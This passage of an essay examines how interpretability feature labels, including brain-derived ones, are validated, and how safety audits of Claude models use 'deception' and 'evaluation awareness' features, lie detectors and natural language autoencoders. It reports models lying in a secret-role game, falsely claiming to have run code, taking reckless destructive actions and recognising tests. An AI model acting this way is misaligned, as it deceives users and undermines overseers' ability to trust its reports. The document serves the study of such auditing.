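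The calculation shows why a borrowed label can be a useful hypothesis but a poor conclusion. A team that tested only features with a P of 0.44 would find the label correct in nearly half of its tests, compared with one in ten at the base rate. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a successful search in the opposite direction, from model to brain. The researchers used selective networks in a model as hypotheses about the brain. They picked out the video clips that engaged each network most, then tested the hypotheses against scans of people watching those clips. They found three reliable networks in the brain. Responses for one of them clustered in the right prefrontal cortex.

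### Ruling out a dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis, like many at the time, did not correct for the number of voxels tested, so it found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

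Their remedy is to run the whole method again on randomized copies of the network. If B copies give scores, and k of them equal or beat the score from the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 if even one copy does as well.

Méloux and colleagues ran this test on classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Classifiers trained on each layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than those trained on the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The researchers randomized only the layers above the initial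 word representations, and the trained model did better than these copies by its last layers.

For feature 812, the team would have to repeat the search as well as the final comparison, training a new SAE on each randomized model, searching all 16,000 features and keeping the best match. The test would be more informative if the randomized models kept the original model's initial word representations. If one of these models produced an equally good match, individual words could account for the correlation, and the trained layers would have added nothing to it.

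Gröger and colleagues use a related control that needs no randomized models. They shuffle which item in one system goes with which item in the other, repeat the search for the best score many times, and find the threshold that these scores seldom exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose that feature 812 correlates at 0.30 with the region, but that the best feature reaches up to 0.25 in 95% of the shuffled searches. The corrected score is only 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. The team should shuffle whole stories, because the method assumes that the shuffled items are interchangeable, which neighbouring scans are not.

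Méloux and colleagues call their own randomization test a very low bar. A feature that tracks embedded clauses would pass it easily, since a network with random weights has learned no grammar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the usual observations equally well, so a method's choice among them is arbitrary. More data of the same kind won't help, so the team needs observations for which the explanations predict different results.

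### From a match to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues set out principles for inferring a network's mechanism from observations inside it, starting with the principle that every such inference depends on how researchers measured the system. They also recommend treating the choice of object, such as a unit, a feature or a group of features, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons selective for it. The team should therefore check whether it can still read Anna's belief from the model without feature 812. It should also train a second SAE, since separately trained SAEs may find different features even when these span much the same set of directions. If nothing like feature 812 reappears, the label may belong to a group of directions.

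A system may also contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can decode the category of a picture from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it. To test whether the model uses feature 812, the team could take the feature's value from a story in which Anna saw her brother move the keys and insert it into the story in which she didn't. If the feature carries her belief and the model uses it, the model's answer should change from the drawer to the shelf.

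Even that result would show only that the feature matters, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from what it does. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but permanent damage to the region causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that can work without the region. To identify a feature's role, the team should predict, before changing it, which later steps will change and which won't. If feature 812 stores Anna's belief, changing it should alter the model's prediction of where she will look for the keys, but not its representation of where they are or its grammar.

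A mechanism also includes the way its parts depend on one another. When a mouse prepares a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to respond. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A model may have similar backups, so if ablating feature 812 has no effect, the team should try ablating it together with other features that carry the same information.

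The last principle is to look for what stays the same across tasks, model sizes and training runs, and then to reconsider whether the original object was the right one. Hu and colleagues intend researchers to return to these questions as evidence comes in. They also hold that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world outside it. The same caution applies when researchers use a finding about the brain to propose a mechanism in a model.

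Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a stricter standard. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to name the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a chosen new way. They must work from a short description, so that they can't simulate every possible change. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no procedure can do this for every system, though it is possible for some simple ones. A team that could correctly specify the smallest edit needed to make the model ignore what Anna believes would have much better grounds for the label than any correlation with a brain region could give.

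### Neutral names and rival labels

Until a team has such evidence, it can give the feature a name that implies less. In a 1976 passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He suggested calling it "G0034" until the researcher can show that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay in the Sequences, describes McDermott's test of replacing suggestive names with meaningless ones to see whether the system still seems impressive.

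The test removes "theory of mind" from the label for feature 812 and leaves only the match with a region of cortex. "Matches region R" is therefore a fair name but not entirely neutral, because readers who know the right temporoparietal junction will infer "theory of mind" themselves. The entry should also give the atlas, the stories, the strength of the match after corrections, and the other regions that matched about as well.

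Neutral names, such as numbers, make a catalogue of 16,000 features hard to search. A suggestive name also helps researchers decide what to test, and listing several possible labels with their probabilities keeps this benefit. Méloux and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version, in which researchers assign a probability to each explanation and update it as results arrive. If the observations can't separate two explanations, the probabilities will show this.

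In this invented example, the team tests feature 812 on the sentence "The recipe requires that the dough rest overnight". The team estimates a 0.9 probability that the feature would be active on this sentence if it tracks embedded clauses, 0.1 if it tracks beliefs or shifts of attention, and 0.3 if it tracks something else.

| Possible label | Before the test | If the feature is inactive | If the feature is active |
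|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Embedded clauses | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Shifts of attention | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Something else | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The sentence is a good way to tell beliefs from clauses, but beliefs remain three times as likely as shifts of attention whatever the result. To tell beliefs from shifts of attention, the team needs a story with a surprise but no false belief, such as one in which a shelf collapses while Anna is watching it.

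## Safety audits that depend on borrowed labels

A safety audit examines a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as deceiving its users. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies the model's release. Most of the evidence is about behaviour, but a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test, so some auditors also examine its activations. They often have to rely on existing feature labels because they have less time before a release than a research team, which can leave a feature unnamed until it has tested it further.

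### Where labels enter an audit

An auditor may search a catalogue of features for worrying labels, such as "deception", and then check whether those features are active on a transcript (the record of a conversation or task). The auditor may take activity as a sign that the model is deceiving someone, and inactivity as evidence that it is honest. A wrong label wastes time during the search, but when the auditor interprets a transcript, it can lead to a false accusation or false reassurance.

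Most of these labels are written descriptions of the passages that activate a feature, and they are often too broad or too narrow. They also use terms from ordinary psychology. "Deception" is something people do, usually to make someone believe a falsehood. A novel about a con man is about deception, but the novelist isn't deceiving anyone. If a feature is active on both the novel and a real con man's emails, the label is justified only in the weakest sense, that the feature responds to deception-related input. The label therefore doesn't show whether the model itself is deceiving someone, which is what an auditor wants to know.

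### Labelled features in the Claude Opus 4.5 audit

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic investigated a conversation with an early version of the model. The model had searched the web and received invented news reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model answered from what it already knew and never mentioned the reports.

The researchers examined the conversation with an SAE of about 3 million features. They interpreted the features by reading passages that strongly activated them. A feature for prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model) was active on the fake reports. A feature for ignoring prompt injections and one they had named "holding back one's true thoughts" were active before and during the answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognized the reports as planted and had internally regarded leaving them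 out as concealment.

The first conclusion is well supported, since the reports were planted and Anthropic trains its models to resist such text. The second depends much more on a feature's label, because the feature could be active whenever an answer omits something relevant, whether or not the model treats the omission as dishonest. Anthropic checked by having the model continue the transcript in other voices, such as an analyst's. In 12 of 30 analyses, the model wrote that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive. This check is useful because it doesn't rely on the label, but what a model writes about a finished transcript may differ from what it computed while answering.

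Another feature, which Anthropic called "fraud/deception", was most active on passages about scams, often ones involving a false identity. It made the model more likely to output the words "fake", "false" and "disguise". It also became active when prompts asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless practice for call-centre staff. Anthropic inferred that the model had learned some connection between roleplay and deception, and could not rule out that the model represented the roleplay as deceptive. The label may be too narrow. A label such as "taking on someone else's identity" would cover both the scams and the call-centre practice, and activity during roleplay would then be no cause for concern.

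Anthropic's best check on labels in this card was a steering experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic inhibited several directions and features associated with evaluation awareness, and inhibited random SAE features as a control. In automated behavioural audits, inhibiting the labelled directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave slightly more. Inhibiting random features had similar but weaker effects, so part of the change came from simply disturbing the model. In a test designed to tempt the model into blackmail, inhibiting some of the labelled directions slightly increased misbehaviour, while inhibiting random features did not.

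The researchers then inhibited the directions labelled as evaluation awareness and refusal while the model answered biology questions, to check whether it was deliberately underperforming. Its scores did not change significantly, and Anthropic reported no evidence of underperformance from this preliminary test. But inhibiting directions unrelated to underperformance would also leave the scores unchanged, so how reassuring the result is depends on how accurate the labels are.

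### The audits of 2026

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to identify features that causally affected the output. This is a better filter than activity alone, but a feature can affect the output and still have the wrong name. Another summary, *Section 4b*, describes how they used features for deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) to flag training transcripts. A third, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that the model's internal activity suggested awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

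In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. This is a stronger claim than saying that a feature for rule-breaking was active. The feature's activity might reflect that an action breaks a rule without that information affecting what the model does next.

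More recent audits use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a whole activation in English instead of giving each feature a fixed name. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how a Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside NLA descriptions and looked for thoughts the model had not expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so the findings can't show how common any of these thoughts are.

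In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. The NLA's description of the activation at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The card's heading, "fabrication awareness", depends on the activation having carried this information, and the NLA adds some evidence that it did.

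The other published example is harder to confirm. During a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the NLA repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the possibility that the scenario was a test appeared briefly in the model's visible reasoning. That fits the NLA's descriptions but doesn't show that the earlier ones were accurate. Anthropic gives no error rate for the descriptions in this part of the card, and reports no experiment in which it altered the activations to see whether the behaviour changed. It did not regard any of the patterns as a sign of significant misalignment.

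Such errors may be common. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test whether a scoring model could pick the true account of an activation from among false ones. The scoring model picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. When the false account was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four claims changed, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. According to the paper, this is because NLA training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed. This favours details that distinguish one activation from another, which needn't be the details that make an account true. An NLA could therefore correctly identify a passage about test results in a coding session but be unreliable about whether the model represented the fact that it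 had never run the test.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests for the uses of NLAs that matter in an audit, such as revealing a silent fabrication. It also extends the method so that an NLA can use several layers and positions at once, handles long transcripts better and makes fewer false claims. Results on every test improved early in NLA training, but extended training made some of the auditing results worse, so an auditor can't assume that the most thoroughly trained NLA is the most reliable.

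By November 2026, Anthropic was using internal evidence to score audit transcripts for evaluation awareness. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

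The percentage is also hard to interpret without the judge's error rates. If the judge flags a share s of the transcripts that deserve it and a share f of those that don't, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If s is 80%, the 43% corresponds to a true share of 51% when f is 5% and 38% when f is 20%. Comparisons between models are safer, provided that s and f are the same for each model.

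A second model's agreement doesn't supply these rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in that audit came largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. If Claude tends to interpret any hint of artificiality as awareness of a test, a Claude investigator and a Claude judge could make the same mistake.

### Whether "deception" features respond to lies

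The most direct test of such labels comes from DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*. They gave models the record of an invented party game in which the model secretly leads one faction. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

The researchers then looked up public SAE features for a Gemma 2 model whose automatic labels concerned deception. The features "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. That label may fit better because the model had a secret role, but it would also fit a player who kept the secret without lying.

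Steering gave a similar result in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The team adjusted more than 100 features whose labels related to deception, and the model still lied about its faction. Steering could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method itself apparently worked. Many of the labels may have described text about deception rather than the model's own lying, or the lying may have depended on many features together, so changing one at a time would do little.

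This evidence is preliminary and covers only one kind of lie, which is unusual because the game encourages lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues also don't report how often each feature was active in lies and in honest answers, which an auditor would need to know. Still, the results contrast usefully with Anthropic's "fraud/deception" feature. Features with very similar names were mostly inactive during lies in one model, while one in another model was active during harmless roleplay.

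The team had more success without labels. It gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and found that overall patterns of SAE activity separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most had labels such as "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". A response that places a trade has to contain an order and a refusal doesn't, so the patterns may have reflected that difference in text rather than a difference in honesty.

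Labels can be useful for choosing a detector's inputs. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" and "deceit". It then trained a classifier on examples of lies and honest answers to set each feature's weight. The detector caught most lies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest answers, but catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10% of honest answers.

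A wrong label does little harm in this design, because the classifier can give that feature a small weight or use it for whatever it really tracks. For the same reason, the detector's accuracy is weak evidence that the labels are right. Comparing it with the accuracy of a detector trained on 1,598 randomly chosen features would show how much the labels contributed.

Researchers can also ignore the labels and look for features that differ between honest and deceptive responses. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activity under instructions to be truthful and instructions to deceive. Some features were highly active under one instruction and nearly silent under the other. But the prompts differed too, so such a feature could be tracking the instruction to lie, whereas an auditor is more concerned with lies that nobody requested.

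*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive. After correcting for the number of features tested, it found 43 whose activity differed reliably between responses that concealed something and responses that confessed it. The result held in separate releases of the data when the analysis covered only the model's responses, but averaging over the whole conversation removed it. A comparison with the model before its training in deception showed that some of the features reflected language patterns that predated that training. These features might respond to evasive wording in any text.

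Features have no clear advantage over the raw activations they come from. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors that used SAE features from a Gemma 2 model mostly did as well as or slightly worse than detectors that used its activations directly, though SAE features improved some scores when the lies involved pressure to cause harm. An auditor who only wants a warning may therefore not need labelled features. Their main attraction is that a person can read the labels and see what triggered the warning, which helps only if the labels are right.

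### How many of the flagged features are real

Even an accurate labelling method can produce mostly wrong "deception" labels if few features concern deception. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, 20 of which concern deception, and the method gives the label to 80% of those 20 and to 2% of the other 9,980. It then labels 16 features correctly and about 200 incorrectly.

| | Labelled "deception" | Not labelled "deception" |
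|---|---|---|
| Truly about deception | 16 | 4 |
| About something else | About 200 | About 9,780 |

Only 16 of the 216 features flagged as "deception" actually represent it, or about 7%. The method labels about 98% of all features correctly, but an auditor who searches for "deception" sees only the flagged ones. Reducing the mislabelling rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 10 wrong labels, and 62% of the flagged features would then be correct.

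The problem could be worse in a larger SAE. If one with 3 million features still had only 20 about deception, a 2% error rate would produce about 60,000 wrong labels. Larger SAEs may divide deception into more specific features, such as flattery or forged documents, which would increase the number of real deception features. Nobody knows how many a current model has.

These figures also help to interpret the steering experiments of DeLeeuw and colleagues. If 7% of their labels were right, about seven features in a set of 100 would be correctly labelled. Wrong labels would therefore explain most of the failures, but probably not all. The correctly labelled features might have responded to descriptions of deception without helping to produce lies.

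### What a silent feature is worth

Suppose next that an auditor has found a feature that is active in 40% of deceptive cases and 5% of honest ones. Before looking at it, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is being deceptive in a particular transcript. If the feature is active, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 47%

If it is silent, the probability is

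(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

An active feature is a good reason to investigate, but an inactive one changes little, even though the auditor knows the feature's error rates, because the feature is inactive in 60% of deceptive cases. Suppose the label has only a 44% chance of being right, as in the illustrative calculation for feature 812, and that if it is wrong, the feature is active in 5% of all cases. An inactive feature then lowers the auditor's estimated probability of deception only to 8.5%.

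Checking more features helps if they fail independently. If five such features were all correctly labelled and inactive, the estimated probability of a lie would fall from 10% to about 1%. But if all five were found by searching for the same word and miss the same kinds of lie, checking the other four adds almost no evidence.

The detector built from 1,598 features shows how the threshold affects both results. In the table, "most lies" means 50%, and the initial suspicion is again 10%.

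| Detector | Lies caught | Honest cases flagged | Suspicion after an alarm | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single invented feature | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |
| Lie detector, strict threshold | 50% | 0.1% | 98% | 5.3% |
| Lie detector, loose threshold | 99% | 10% | 52% | 0.1% |

With the strict threshold, an alarm is nearly conclusive evidence of a lie, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of honesty. The loose threshold misses few lies, so the absence of an alarm is strong evidence of honesty, though an alarm only justifies a closer look. An auditor could use the strict threshold to identify lies and the loose one to rule them out. But the researchers measured these rates on the same kind of material as the detector's training examples, and a model in use may tell other kinds of lie.

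### When it is enough that labels direct further tests

Auditors can reply that they don't treat labels as findings. Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into separating it into components, describing what each does, and validating the descriptions. On their account, a description is a hypothesis until researchers validate it, and they revise it if it fails. A label such as "deception" would then be a reason to look more closely at a feature or transcript, as in the weak form of reverse inference in brain imaging.

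The invented SAE example supports this reply. An auditor who tests its features at random needs about 500 tests to find each real deception feature, while one who tests only the flagged features needs about 14. The list of flagged features is therefore very useful to an auditor who plans to check all of them, even though 93% of the labels are wrong.

The defence holds only if auditors do the checks and the checks can contradict the label. If a feature called "deception" leads an auditor to a transcript in which the model claimed to have run code it never ran, the transcript establishes the problem and the label no longer matters. If the auditor instead concludes that the model "knew" its action was wrong, the transcript may contain nothing that could confirm this, which leaves the label as the main evidence. A reviewer who sees the label before reading the transcript may also interpret ambiguous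 behaviour to fit it.

The reply doesn't address transcripts in which the labelled features were inactive. An auditor who investigates only flagged transcripts never checks these, and the four deception features that the labelling missed won't lead the auditor to any transcripts. To find out how much the labels miss, an auditor also has to examine some unflagged transcripts, preferably including some in which other researchers have planted a known deception.

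Auditors can also rely less on names by using another criterion to choose features. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that compared a model before and after training that made it misbehave. The researchers started with the features whose activity had changed most. A wrong name can't keep a feature off that list, but someone still has to interpret the features on it.

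### Proposals for brain-grounded safety tools

None of the audits described above names a feature by matching it to a brain region. Using brain data to make AI safer is still a proposal. Merlin and Toneva cite Mineault and colleagues (2024) for the view that language models whose activity resembles the brain's may be safer and more trustworthy. They also cite experiments in which further training on brain recordings made a speech model better at tasks involving meaning. Andric's suggestion that brain recordings filter out irrelevant statistical relationships is a more specific reason to use them for steering.

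So far, the evidence is mostly about competence. Merlin and Toneva's experiments tested language ability, not honesty or safety. A model could understand language better and still lie, and a close match with a human brain wouldn't rule out deception, since people lie too.

Models often get human-like results by other means, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a reason for caution about labels in particular. Some image models recognize an elephant more by its skin than its shape, and others have identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A label borrowed from the brain makes it easy to overlook such differences, which an audit is supposed to find.

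Brain labels might be most useful for checking whether a model tracks its overseer's beliefs, since deceiving someone usually requires this. Suppose an auditor finds that feature 812 is inactive while a coding agent reports to its supervisor. Perhaps the agent isn't tracking the supervisor's beliefs. But the feature may instead track embedded clauses, which a terse report can lack, or it may track beliefs only in stories like those the volunteers read. There is no well-tested brain label for deception itself, since Varoquaux and colleagues' large brain decoder had no category for it.

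### What an audit report should state about each label

If a conclusion depends on a label, readers need enough information to judge the label. The table shows what that information could look like for Anthropic's "fraud/deception" feature and for feature 812. The rival names are suggestions.

| Item | "Fraud/deception" feature | Feature 812 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Passages that strongly activate it | A match with a brain region over short stories |
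| Known disputes | Whether roleplay counts as deception | Whether the region handles beliefs or attention |
| Rival names | "False identity", "playing a character" | "Embedded clauses", "surprise", "people" |
| Causal tests | It promotes words such as "fake"; no reported test of its effect on lying | None yet |
| Error rates | Active in some harmless roleplay; frequency not reported | Unknown |

Auditors should describe the source of a label in enough detail for someone else to repeat the labelling. For a written description, they should state who or what wrote it and from which passages. For a match with a brain region, they should include how many features the team searched. They should also disclose if a language model wrote the label and a related model checked it.

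Disputes and rival names matter most when they would change the audit's conclusion. Calling a feature "fraud" rather than "scams" hardly affects an audit, but a developer would respond quite differently to "fraud" than to "playing a character". The audit report should include at least one case that separates the main label from its strongest rival. For the "fraud/deception" feature, this could be a lie that involves no false identity, such as falsely claiming to have tested some code.

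A causal test should include a control, such as steering with random features, which Anthropic used, and the report should give both results. It should also state which behaviour changed, because a feature that makes a model write "fake" more often may have no effect on whether the model lies.

To measure the error rates of a feature labelled as deception, auditors need transcripts in which someone has independently established whether the model deceived anyone. The audit report should give the shares of deceptive and honest transcripts in which the feature was active at the audit's threshold, with separate figures for different kinds of lie. The honest transcripts should include harmless roleplay, fiction and discussions of fraud, because a feature that only responds to the topic will be wrong most often there. If nobody has measured these rates, auditors can still use the feature to choose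 which transcripts to read, but they shouldn't cite its inactivity as evidence that the model is honest.
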